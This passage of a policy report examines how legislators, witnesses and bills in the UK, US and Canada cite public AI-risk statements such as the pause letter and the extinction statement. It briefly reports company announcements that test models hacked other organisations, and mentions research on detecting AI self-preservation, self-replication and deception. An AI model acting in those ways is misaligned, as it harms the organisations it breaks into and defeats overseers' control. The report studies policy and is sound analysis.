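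Fairfax again quoted the sentence he had read out in 2023, but only its first half. He said that MI5's warning only followed on from that of Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, and that extinction risk should be "*the* global priority". He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. The extinction statement supports the first request but not the other two, because it proposes no policy.

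Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, another Conservative, quoted the extinction statement and then the pause letter. He said hundreds of experts had "recently" signed the first, although they had signed it two years and seven months earlier. He introduced the second as a separate letter from Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others, without giving its date, and said in the present tense that it "calls for a moratorium on the next generation of AI" until people understand the technology better.

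By January 2026 companies had released several generations of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the letter's threshold, and Musk's company, xAI, had trained some of them. A listener who didn't know the history would have thought Musk was asking for a halt that winter. Goldsmith needed the letter only to show that informed people were afraid, so its age mattered less, though he might have told the House how old it was.

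Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick (Labour) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed "a statement that others have referred to today". She was arguing only that even the companies seemed to accept the scale of the risk. Clement-Jones gave his signing of the Red Lines call as a reason for agreeing with Fairfax.

None of the speakers cited the superintelligence statement, although two of them asked for almost exactly what it proposes. This is probably because their argument depended on the fears of the people building AI. The heads of the three laboratories signed the extinction statement but were not among the initial signers of the superintelligence statement. The extinction statement was therefore more useful to quote, even though it doesn't propose the policy the two speakers wanted.

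Goldsmith also urged the government to join the "numerous UK parliamentarians", many of them in the room, who had called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it could be controlled. He was probably referring to the cross-party statement that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had promoted in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). This appeal therefore does not count as a citation of the Future of Life Institute's text.

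The order of speaking may also have affected the count. Baroness Cass, who spoke eighth, said she could discard some of her quotations because members had already heard them. She didn't say which ones. If they included the extinction statement, speaking earlier would have added a citation.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, did not name any of the statements, but he discussed the MI5 warning, which he said was about responsibility rather than "panic or science fiction scenarios". He described the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models and funding of up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced systems controllable. His closest remark to an answer on prohibition was that "Safety is not about stopping progress."

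### Questions that relied on other sources

The Lords discussed superintelligence again on 26 January and 3 February, in the short exchanges with ministers that begin a day's sitting. No one cited any of the four statements in either session, although one of the statements calls for a ban on superintelligence.

On 26 January the opening questioner quoted MI5 again, along with the AI Security Institute's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The minister, whom Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) identifies as Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied in Westminster Brief's copy that the institute's research was advice "the Government listen to and take very seriously". Scully had answered a question about the pause letter by questioning its signatures. A minister can hardly challenge a government institute that way, which may be why members who wanted agreement quoted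 the institute instead of the letter.

Another member said that many of those developing AI had "repeatedly requested tighter controls on their activities". This is at most an allusion to one of the statements, since it could also refer to company heads' testimony to the US Congress or to years of interviews.

Members cited more sources in the questions of 3 February, recorded in a further Hansard report. Baroness Berger, who had asked when superintelligence would arrive, quoted the head of the International Monetary Fund, and Lord Markham mentioned Musk's forecast that robots would outnumber people. Lord Tarassenko cited the second *International AI Safety Report*, published that day with guidance from 100 experts in 30 countries. Its chair, Bengio, signed the pause letter. A new scientific assessment was more useful than a letter from 2023 to a member asking about the pace of progress.

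In his reply to Tarassenko, Leong said the AI Security Institute tests models "against clear red lines", such as self-replication and deception. He was describing the institute's own tests, not the Red Lines call, though a keyword search for the call could return his reply.

The table gives the purpose of every UK citation except the two from the debate of 29 January.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Purpose |
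|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Commons questioner | Pause letter | asks for a response |
| 30 March 2023 | Lords questioner | Pause letter | request to adopt the pause |
| 17 April 2023 | Scully | Pause letter | foil, then support for existing policy |
| 17 April 2023 | Foreign Office | Pause letter | sets it aside as not aimed at governments |
| 24 July 2023 | Fairfax | Extinction statement | authority for a claim of risk |
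| 24 July 2023 | Skidelsky | Pause letter | foil |
| 24 July 2023 | Clement-Jones | Pause letter | sign of divided opinion |
| 10 December 2025 | Mohamed | Extinction statement | authority for a claim of risk |
| 10 December 2025 | Lake | Superintelligence statement | request to adopt the prohibition |
| 8 January 2026 | Fairfax | Extinction statement | authority for a claim of risk |
| 8 January 2026 | Goldsmith | Extinction statement | authority for a claim of risk |
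| 8 January 2026 | Goldsmith | Pause letter | authority for a claim of risk |
| 8 January 2026 | Ritchie | Extinction statement | authority for a claim of risk |
| 8 January 2026 | Clement-Jones | Red Lines call | declares his own position |

All five citations of the extinction statement serve as authority for a claim of risk. Only Baroness Foster, who gave the numbers of signers on 29 January, used a statement mainly as evidence of wide support. Some passages could fit two rows, since any list of famous signers shows both support and expertise.

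### The US Congress

American legislators reacted to the pause letter immediately, but in comments to reporters. Senator Mike Rounds, the leading Republican in the Senate's AI caucus, warned on the day the news broke that a pause could raise "national security" concerns, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*. But Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, told Fox News the next day that Musk was "rightfully being cautious" and that he agreed with putting the brakes on. These responses to the letter are clearer than most of those in Hansard, but they don't count as citations here because the interviews are not official documents.

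Three keyword searches of the Congressional Record, made in December 2026, found no floor speech that cites any of the four statements. This is weak evidence that no such speech exists, because the search results show only a few lines of each speech. A fuller check might start with 2023, when the pause letter was new. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, spoke about AI on 13 June (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), Marsha Blackburn did so the next day, and John Thune did so in November.

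Schumer's speech of 15 May 2024 cites neither of the statements that existed at the time, which is a more telling omission. He was presenting the Senate's bipartisan roadmap for AI policy, which came out of nine forums that more than 70 senators had attended at least once. In the Congressional Record (2024) he talks about jobs, bias, privacy, elections and intellectual property, and recommends $32 billion in emergency funding to keep the United States ahead. He does not mention a pause or extinction, and neither statement would have done much to support his case for innovation, which he calls "our North Star".

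Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had reason to cite the letters and statements but named none of them. On 25 February 2026 he told the Senate that he would soon introduce legislation to ban new AI data centres (Congressional Record, 2026). To show what AI could do to jobs, he quoted industry leaders instead. He quoted Elon Musk on robots replacing all jobs, Bill Gates on humans not being needed "for most things", and Dario Amodei on AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". He also cited Demis Hassabis's claim that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, and multiplied the two figures to get a hundred times the impact.

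He relied on conversations for his warning about losing control of AI. Researchers in California had told him that the companies were building the plane as they flew it. He said Hinton and other experts "have told me that there is a real chance" of humans losing control to AI. He proposed slowing AI development to "give democracy a chance to catch up".

Sanders cited none of the statements in this speech, so a citation count does not show how much it has in common with them. At least four of the people he quoted or relied on had signed one. Musk signed the pause letter, Hassabis and Amodei the extinction statement, and Hinton the superintelligence statement. Sanders drew on their authority directly through their own remarks, which were often newer and more specific than anything in a joint text. The extinction statement would have been little help with his main subject, work.

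Quotations from individuals also spread easily between legislatures. Neil Duncan-Jordan, the MP for Poole, had used the same line from Musk about robots and jobs in the Westminster Hall debate eleven weeks earlier. A count could record, separately from citations, each signer whom a speaker quotes as an individual, but it still couldn't show whether signing influenced the speaker's choice. Senators would probably quote Musk and Gates about AI even if neither had signed anything.

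Conversations are harder to record. If Hinton persuades a senator in person, the official record may contain only his name or nothing at all, with no text from the conversation for a search to find.

The resemblance between the two requests is real but loose. The pause letter's signers also wanted time for institutions to catch up. They would have stopped training above a certain level of capability, however, while Sanders would stop construction, partly to limit electricity prices and environmental damage. His speech is at most an allusion to the letter, and a search for "moratorium" would overstate the connection by finding the word up to four times. (It might find only three, since the printed page breaks one of them across two lines.)

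By that summer, members could cite more recent events. On 10 August 2026, Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to the Speaker of the House to request open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The letter opens with announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their test models had hacked other organisations. A break-in from the previous month gives legislators a stronger reason to request a hearing than a warning from three years earlier.

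### Canada and the European Parliament

In Canada, no legislator is known to have cited any of the four statements on the floor, but members of several parties have signed a separate campaign statement from ControlAI, which also helped Fairfax with his January speech. The signers want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists nine MPs and seven senators as signers, including the Liberals Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, four Conservatives, and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs.

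The campaign text seems to draw on the extinction statement, since it compares the risk to nuclear war and invokes warnings from Nobel laureates, leading scientists and company heads. Fairfax had introduced his quotation from the statement with almost the same list of people. A Canadian member who repeated the list in the House of Commons would be alluding to the statement indirectly, perhaps without having read it. The campaign text itself is not an official document, and signing it does not count as a citation.

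It is unknown whether any of the sixteen has done so, because the count does not cover Canada's parliamentary debates. It also does not cover debates in the European Parliament, where the obvious members to check first would be Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, who both signed the Red Lines call.

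## Committee testimony, hearing papers and research briefings

At least four passages in US Senate papers from 2023 cite the pause letter or the extinction statement, two for each. The president of the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the pause letter, wrote two of the passages, and another invited expert wrote a third. The fourth is a remark by Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, who mentioned a pause only to say it would not happen.

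The figure is based on the spoken record of a July 2023 hearing, two witnesses' written statements to it, the first part of a May 2023 hearing, and a statement to a Senate forum in October 2023. It excludes the later questions in the May hearing, UK committee reports and the House of Lords Library's January 2026 briefing. It also excludes all testimony since October 2025, so it cannot show whether witnesses have cited the superintelligence statement.

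### What the senators said

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held its first hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, eight weeks after the date of the pause letter. Richard Blumenthal chaired, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as the senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI.

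In the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), nobody mentions the letter in the opening statements or during the first six senators' questions. Montgomery came closest when she said that "we don't have to slam the brakes on innovation", which is an allusion at most. Seven more senators attended, including Cory Booker of New Jersey, who said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", as quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). The later questions are therefore the first place to look for more citations.

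Blumenthal also put into the record a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, dated the day before the hearing. It takes up about three of nearly 1,500 printed pages. He submitted nine other documents with it, including a letter from the company Stability AI and a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The ten documents came from groups that disagree with one another, so he was compiling a complete file rather than endorsing any of them. The memorandum's entry in the table of contents doesn't count as a citation of the letter.

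Much of the May discussion concerned ideas that were also in the letter's second, milder list of requests. Altman suggested licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level organisation for AI. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences, and Altman agreed. Montgomery thought existing regulators could handle most AI regulation. The letter should not be credited with this interest in licensing, because the company witness who supported licensing most strongly was Altman, whose laboratory the letter would have stopped.

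On 25 July the subcommittee heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter. The Press Herald mentioned this in its report of the hearing and called Bengio the most prominent AI researcher to have signed. Blumenthal introduced both men at some length but did not mention their signatures.

The July transcript is also called *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), with a different subtitle. In it Blumenthal raises a pause once, about three-quarters of the way through. Hawley had been complaining that OpenAI relied on contract workers in Kenya who earned less than $4 an hour. Blumenthal agreed that Americans should have such jobs and said they would need training. He then said that "some of the experts have written that we should pause AI development", but "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush without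 enough law enforcers, returned to the subject of American workers, and asked the witnesses which countries were America's closest competitors.

Two of the experts who had asked for a pause sat in front of him, but he didn't ask them about it and neither volunteered an answer.

His remark is a doubtful citation of the pause letter. He gave no title, sponsor or date, and did not mention six months. Of the four statements, only the pause letter fits his description of a text in which experts ask for a pause, and Leach also takes him to mean it. But individual experts had written articles with similar demands. The remark counts as a citation only under a loose definition, and without it no senator in these papers cites the letter.

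Asked about competitors, Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, said Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from them. He described most of their systems as copies that were not nearly as good as the American ones, and named the UK as the closest competitor. His reply bears on an argument opponents of a pause often make, that China would use the time to catch up, but nobody made the connection.

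The pause letter received half a sentence, though senators cited other documents fully when they had a use for them. In May, Hawley opened his questions with a research paper on whether language models can predict public opinion. He gave its title, named its four authors, explained the result and asked what it meant for elections. In July he asked to put a Wall Street Journal article about the Kenyan workers into the record. It is the only outside document that the July volume lists as a member's submission.

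In separate remarks, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said, "Instead of riling fears and pausing AI development, let's pause before we regulate", arguing that Congress understood too little about AI to do more good than harm. He identified no letter, so this is an allusion, but it shows that "pause" had become familiar enough for an opponent to use against regulation.

### How the extinction statement reached the chair

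There is better evidence that Blumenthal had come across the extinction statement, although he never cited it. In May he quoted Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman replied that he feared his industry would do "significant harm to the world".

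The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement two weeks later. When Blumenthal opened the July hearing, he spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and said this threat had been "mentioned by many more than just the three of you".

That wording closely resembles a passage in Russell's written testimony, which his research centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). Russell quotes the extinction statement in full and says that all three witnesses that day had signed it, along with many other leading researchers and company heads. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that he had read this testimony, and he later repeated Russell's story about Lord Rutherford, the physicist who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

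So Blumenthal was probably alluding to the extinction statement, and probably got it from Russell. This may be conceptual use, since in May he had heard a warning about human survival and taken it to be about jobs. The evidence for this is weak, because he could also have learned from two months of news coverage, and in July he still called the loss of jobs potentially one of the worst nightmares.

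Russell's written testimony quotes the extinction statement directly after a joke about humanity being "out of the office" when aliens emailed to announce their arrival. At the hearing, he told the joke and then moved on to bias and disinformation. He presumably cut the quotation to save time. The Government Publishing Office printed the written statements as images without searchable text, so a text search of the official volume finds the joke but not the citation.

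### What the witnesses asked for instead

*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) never mentions the letter Bengio had signed four months earlier, though it goes further than the letter in some ways. Bengio asks for criminal law to restrict or prohibit developing and deploying AI systems with dangerous capabilities. In a longer list near the end, he asks for strict requirements or bans on developing certain highly advanced systems "until we have clear evidence of their safety". He means systems likely to acquire goals of their own, and gives those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) as an example.

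Bengio's proposed rule has no time limit, so a developer could not go ahead until it produced the evidence. The pause letter, by contrast, would have let laboratories resume training after six months.

When Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election, Bengio also offered a narrower suggestion in his oral testimony. He said one immediate fix would be to stop releasing large trained models for anyone to download and adapt. Government could act on this, he said, because only a few companies could make such models. The pause letter was about training, so it would not have stopped a company from releasing a model it had already trained.

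Russell and Amodei also wanted ways to stop dangerous systems, but mostly at a later stage. Under Russell's proposed recall, a developer would have to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or helped terrorists build biological weapons, until the developer could show that this would never happen again. He thought the threat of going out of business would push companies to understand their own products. Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests, including tests by outside experts, before the public could use them. He expected AI to make large-scale biological attacks much easier within two to three years.

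| Source | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | at least six months |
| Bengio, in writing | development of some highly advanced systems, if regulators choose a ban | clear evidence of safety |
| Bengio, in the hearing | release of more large trained models | no end given |
| Russell | sale of systems that break set rules | the developer shows it won't recur |
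| Amodei | public release of untested models | they pass the tests |

The table shows why counting citations understates what the signers had in common with the letter. Both signers still wanted government to be able to stop AI systems, but neither told the senators that thousands of people had recently signed a broadly similar request.

None of the witnesses proposed a pause when Hawley asked each of them, at the end of the hearing, for one or at most two things that Congress should do right away. Russell called for a regulatory agency and the removal of misbehaving systems from the market. Bengio wanted as much investment in safety as the world spends on making AI more capable. Amodei recommended testing and auditing, and warned that rules needed to be in place by 2025 or 2026, perhaps even 2024.

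One likely reason is timing, since about two-thirds of the letter's six months had passed. Blumenthal had also asked for specific proposals from which to write laws, and a request that laboratories halt temporarily doesn't give a legislator much to draft.

Another reason may be technical. Russell wrote that researchers could not yet define a rule that would prohibit only the systems posing a risk to human existence, or identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. The pause letter avoided this problem by using GPT-4 as a crude threshold. That is tolerable for six months, but in a permanent statute it would prohibit many harmless systems as the technology improved. Russell therefore proposed rules about behaviour, which he called necessary but not sufficient for safety.

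Russell probably also chose to quote the extinction statement because of who was on the panel. Amodei had signed it too, so Russell could present a company head and two academics as agreeing about the danger, whereas the pause letter would have divided them. British peers later seem to have preferred the extinction statement for much the same reason.

Bengio's acknowledgements contain another link that a search for the statements would miss. He thanks twenty people for comments on his testimony, including Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks's comments may have been entirely technical, but people who organise public statements also help to prepare testimony, and their input can reach senators even when no one cites the statements.

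### An organiser cites his own letter

The Future of Life Institute connected its letter to the July hearing in a press statement, which is not an official document. The statement, published the same day as the hearing, quoted its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that the world's leading experts agreed on a pause, "as demonstrated in the March letter" (Future of Life Institute, 2023). He wanted the federal government to have the power to impose one. Two of the experts he presumably meant had just spent more than two hours with the senators and had not asked for a pause.

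Senator Chuck Schumer invited the Institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, to his closed-door AI Insight Forum of 24 October 2023. Schumer's office published Tegmark's paper for the session, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), which contains the fullest account of the pause letter in any of these papers. Tegmark quotes from the letter, gives the threshold and length of the proposed pause, and explains that it was meant to let institutions and safety research catch up with the companies. He also quotes the extinction statement and names three of the company heads who signed it.

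He says that more than 30,000 "experts, researchers, industry figures, and other leaders" signed the pause letter. The total is about right, but the Institute let anyone sign, so the signers were not necessarily all experts or leaders. A senator who repeated his description would unknowingly overstate the letter's authority.

Tegmark complains that many headlines missed an important qualification in the letter, which called only for a step back from a race towards ever-larger and less predictable systems, not a pause on AI development in general. He divides AI into three groups. Narrow systems do one kind of task, and controllable general-purpose systems do many tasks at up to roughly the level of the brightest people. Uncontrollable systems, which he says people often call superintelligence, far exceed humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thinks the first two groups can supply nearly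 all the benefits people hope for, so a country would lose very little by giving up the third.

This was a reasonable argument to bring to a forum on innovation, and he supported it with the history of nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, American regulators did not authorise construction of a new nuclear plant for more than thirty years. He argued that better oversight could have prevented the accident and saved the industry. The comparison is relevant to senators who fear that regulation will hold back growth, though it won't convince someone who thinks AI companies are already too cautious.

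He then makes five recommendations:

- independent audits and licences for highly capable general-purpose systems and for AI in high-risk uses
- cybersecurity standards, and registration of large computing resources and training runs
- a central federal authority for general-purpose AI
- liability for developers whose general-purpose systems cause harm
- more federal money for safety research

By October 2023, even the president of the organisation that sponsored the letter was asking the Senate only for milder measures. All five resemble requests on the letter's second list, and none is a six-month pause.

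The first recommendation goes further, however. Tegmark says that regulators should grant no licence to develop uncontrollable AI, at least until it is absolutely certain that sufficient protocols exist to keep it in check. This is close to the superintelligence statement, which his institute published two years later almost to the day. The statement requires broad scientific agreement instead of certainty about protocols, and it adds a requirement for strong public support. Any similar wording in a Senate paper from 2024 might reflect the Institute's influence, but it could not have come from the superintelligence statement, which had not yet been published.

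Tegmark's statement adds two citations to the count but is weak evidence that the Senate had taken up either text, since an organiser will cite his own letter whenever he can. The invitation is stronger evidence because Schumer's office chose whom to hear, but the office may have invited him for his research at MIT or to balance a panel that included people from industry.

Evidence of uptake would have to come from someone who had no part in the letter. Schumer cited neither text in his May 2024 speech presenting the forums' roadmap.

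### Staff research

Researchers who write for members of Congress have less reason than witnesses to promote a letter, so their papers would be a useful check on testimony. The one clear result is that the Congressional Research Service's June 2023 overview of generative AI does not mention the pause letter, then less than three months old. The service may have thought the letter too short-lived or too political for a general introduction. A single overview can't show what the service told members in other papers or in its confidential answers to their individual requests.

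### A study of the six hearings

Leach suggests why senators gave the pause so little attention. The study covers all six of the subcommittee's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people testified over about 15 hours. The later hearings dealt with legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

Leach first listed the witnesses with their employers and the interests they represented, then marked passages of up to six lines that expressed a broad idea about AI and grouped them into themes. Leach looked in particular for ideas that rest on a belief in technological progress or on the industry's own account of the public interest. This method can show that an idea was present and how people used it, but it is less suited to showing how common the idea was, because the study gives no totals for its themes and reports no second reader who checked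 the grouping.

Leach found three ideas that company witnesses often expressed and senators took up. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer. Altman told the May hearing that OpenAI's systems could not yet do such things, but in Leach's account the senators tended to drop this qualification. The second is that AI is inevitable. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building technology that carries American values, so restricting them would help China.

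Blumenthal's remark about a pause is one of the main examples of the second idea. Leach argues that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat a pause as impossible even though he knew that experts had asked for one, and notes in a footnote that Bengio and Russell signed the letter calling for it. This seems right as a reading of that one sentence, because Blumenthal said that a pause wouldn't happen and gave no reason why it would be harmful or badly designed.

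Leach goes further and says that Blumenthal ruled out any law that would slow AI or "meaningfully shape" its development. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript doesn't support that. At the same hearing, Blumenthal called for licences for companies doing high-risk AI work, independent testing, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and an agency with real enforcement power. He said the purpose of the hearing was to write "real laws, enforceable laws". His comparison with the gold rush was partly a complaint that there were too few law enforcers. He thought that AI would keep advancing and that Congress should regulate it, as do many people who oppose a pause.

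The study's figures for industry witnesses also need care. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the study's appendix lists 21 participants. It classifies eight of them only as technology industry and three more, including Bengio and Marcus, as industry and something else. A total of ten therefore requires counting at least two of those three, including at least one of Bengio and Marcus, as industry representatives. Counting Bengio this way is awkward because he had signed a letter asking the industry to stop.

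A smaller problem is that Leach relied on spoken testimony. Russell told the senators that general-purpose AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and Leach objects in a footnote that Russell did not explain the figure. Russell had explained it in his written testimony. It is the present value of raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which he equates with a roughly tenfold increase in the world's output. A study of how witnesses used the pause letter would therefore need to include their written statements.

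The hardest thing to establish is who influenced whom. As an example of senators repeating the industry's ideas, Leach compares Booker's line about the genie to a nearly identical one from William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Blumenthal described AI as "an inexorable flow of development" in his opening remarks in July, before any witness spoke that day. He may have picked up the idea from Altman in May or in private meetings with companies. He may equally have concluded, after years of trying to regulate social media, that Congress was unlikely to stop anything in six months.

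## Bills, findings clauses and resolutions

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement in the findings clause of a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, which neither text proposes. Six months later he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence. This bill is much closer to the superintelligence statement's proposal, but they did not mention either text in their announcement.

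At least four passages in federal bills and related documents cite one of the four statements. Three cite the pause letter and one cites the superintelligence statement. The count covers the text, summary and press release of the data centre bill, a congressman's web page about a research bill, and the first announcement and summary of the superintelligence ban. It includes repeated quotations only once. It excludes the final text of the ban and all state bills, so the true total could well be higher.

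### One bill and its papers

A bill usually comes with other documents, and a citation carries less weight the further it is from the text that members vote on. If Congress passed Sanders's data centre bill, both chambers would adopt everything listed after "Congress finds that", including the reference to the pause letter, but these findings would not themselves prohibit anyone from building anything.

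A sponsor's memorandum or section-by-section summary explains a bill to colleagues and the public. Nobody votes on it, but a court interpreting an unclear law might read it for evidence of what the sponsor meant. A press release carries the least weight because it represents only one or two offices, whose staff can choose different evidence for each audience. Press releases and members' web pages barely meet this report's definition of an official document, so two of the four passages are weaker than the other two.

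Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, has documents of nearly all these kinds, and their citations differ.

| Text | Pause letter | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings clause | title, month and a long quotation | quotation without title or date |
| Operative text | no mention | no mention |
| Section-by-section summary | same quotation | same quotation |
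| Press release | year and two short quotations | no mention |

The summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), adds nothing to the count because it repeats the findings almost word for word. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), names Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as signers of the pause letter, while the findings name Musk, Steve Wozniak and Evan Sharp, a co-founder of Pinterest. The findings probably leave Bengio out of that entry because the next one names him as a signer of the superintelligence statement, which the release does not mention.

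Someone who read only the release would therefore think Sanders had cited just one statement. Searching the bill for "Future of Life" would find neither text, because the findings never name the sponsor of either.

The spaces for a number and a committee are blank in the version Sanders released, so an official print might differ.

### What the findings contain

The findings take up about five of the bill's thirteen pages. Sanders begins with ten people who, he says, "have warned about catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. That description fits Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, but not Mark Zuckerberg, who is listed only as building a Manhattan-sized data centre in Louisiana. Jeff Bezos is listed because he has reportedly pushed his staff to plan for a fully automated Amazon. Five of the ten entries give the person's wealth, including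 $826.6 billion for Musk, so anyone voting for the bill would also have endorsed these figures.

Many of these quotations had already appeared in Sanders's floor speech of 25 February, in which he cited none of the four statements. The two joint texts appear in a second list, of people who "have called for regulation and reasonable pauses". Its other four entries are individuals:

- Musk, who said in 2025 that he would slow down AI and robotics if he could
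- Demis Hassabis, who would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused
- Dario Amodei, who favours trying to slow down if other countries do
- Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that the leading developers needed some coordination and that the world needed regulation

None of the four calls for an unconditional pause. The pause letter does, and it specifies a length and a threshold, so the claim that experts have called for "reasonable pauses" depends heavily on it. Without it, Sanders would have been relying on one company head who would support a pause if everyone else paused, another who would try to slow down if other countries did, and a third who would slow down if he could. The superintelligence statement supports the claim less directly, because a prohibition with no end date goes further than a pause.

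The quotation from the pause letter is long and accurate. It begins with four rhetorical questions, about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control, then skips to the request for a six-month pause and ends with the call for governments to impose a moratorium. It stops before the qualification that Max Tegmark had complained about in his 2023 statement to the Senate, that the signers did not want to pause AI development in general, and leaves out milder requests such as audits and liability.

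Sanders credits the letter to "more than 1,000" people, which was the count in its first week. Tens of thousands had signed since. His staff may have taken the number from early press coverage or wanted to count only signers with some standing.

Sanders's entry on the superintelligence statement understates the range of its supporters, attributing it to Hinton, Bengio "and other technology leaders". Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and several faith leaders also signed it, and the breadth of that list was the main difference between it and earlier statements. But Sanders was listing experts and company heads, so naming Prince Harry would not have strengthened his list.

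The findings omit the extinction statement, although they name three of its signatories, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The statement proposes no policy, so it would not have fit the list of people calling for regulation and pauses. It could have gone in the first list, where Hinton's estimate serves a similar purpose.

### What the bill would stop

The operative text would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre. The ban would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks of 20 kilowatts or more each.

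The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring, among other things, that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject a data centre

Even then, one of those laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

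The press release calls this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", which overstates the bill's effect. A laboratory could still train a system far more powerful than GPT-4 in its existing data centres the day after the bill became law. The shortage of new computing capacity would slow laboratories later, perhaps considerably, but the pause letter's signers wanted training above a threshold to stop immediately. The bill would also stop construction of data centres that only run existing models, which the signers did not oppose.

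The match with the superintelligence statement is weaker still. The word "superintelligence" occurs only in the findings, and ending the moratorium does not require scientific consensus. An act of Congress might count as public buy-in, but most of the conditions concern jobs, electricity and the environment. The closest match to either text is the review of AI products before release, since the pause letter's second list includes auditing and certification.

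### A bill that starts from the pause's failure

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, also refers to the pause letter, but to argue that Congress needs another approach. On his office's page *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, he writes that in 2023 "Elon Musk and others" argued for pausing AI research for six months. "The pause didn't happen," he adds, "nor is any future pause likely."

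Sherman's bill would authorise research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement and testing methods. Researchers would look for ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman says society spends trillions of dollars on making AI more powerful and on defence against China and Russia, and he thinks the country should start spending a "few million" on this problem.

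Sherman doesn't give the letter's title or sponsor, but the year, the six-month period and Musk's name are enough to identify it. His account is imprecise. The signers asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, not in AI research, and wanted researchers to use the time to work on safety. They also didn't base their case on self-awareness. The passage that Sanders quotes is about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which an AI could do without self-awareness. Sherman seems to have described the letter to fit the danger his own bill addresses.

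Sherman dismisses the request that made the letter famous but proposes one of its milder requests that few people remember, public money for technical safety research. He doesn't credit the letter for this idea, which is common enough that it may have come from elsewhere.

He says he developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Soares supports a far stricter policy than the pause letter's, but the bill he helped with would not halt any AI development. Both men may have thought that a grant programme was as much as Congress would accept.

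### From a letter to a ban

By August 2026 Sanders had turned from data centres to AI development itself. He wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg urging them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). He said he and his colleagues would introduce legislation to pause AI development if the three did not take appropriate action.

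The pause letter has the same structure, asking laboratories to stop voluntarily and governments to step in if they don't. Sanders knew that passage, since he had quoted it in the March findings. But senators often warn companies and then threaten legislation, and the Examiner reports no reference to the letter, so this was at most an allusion.

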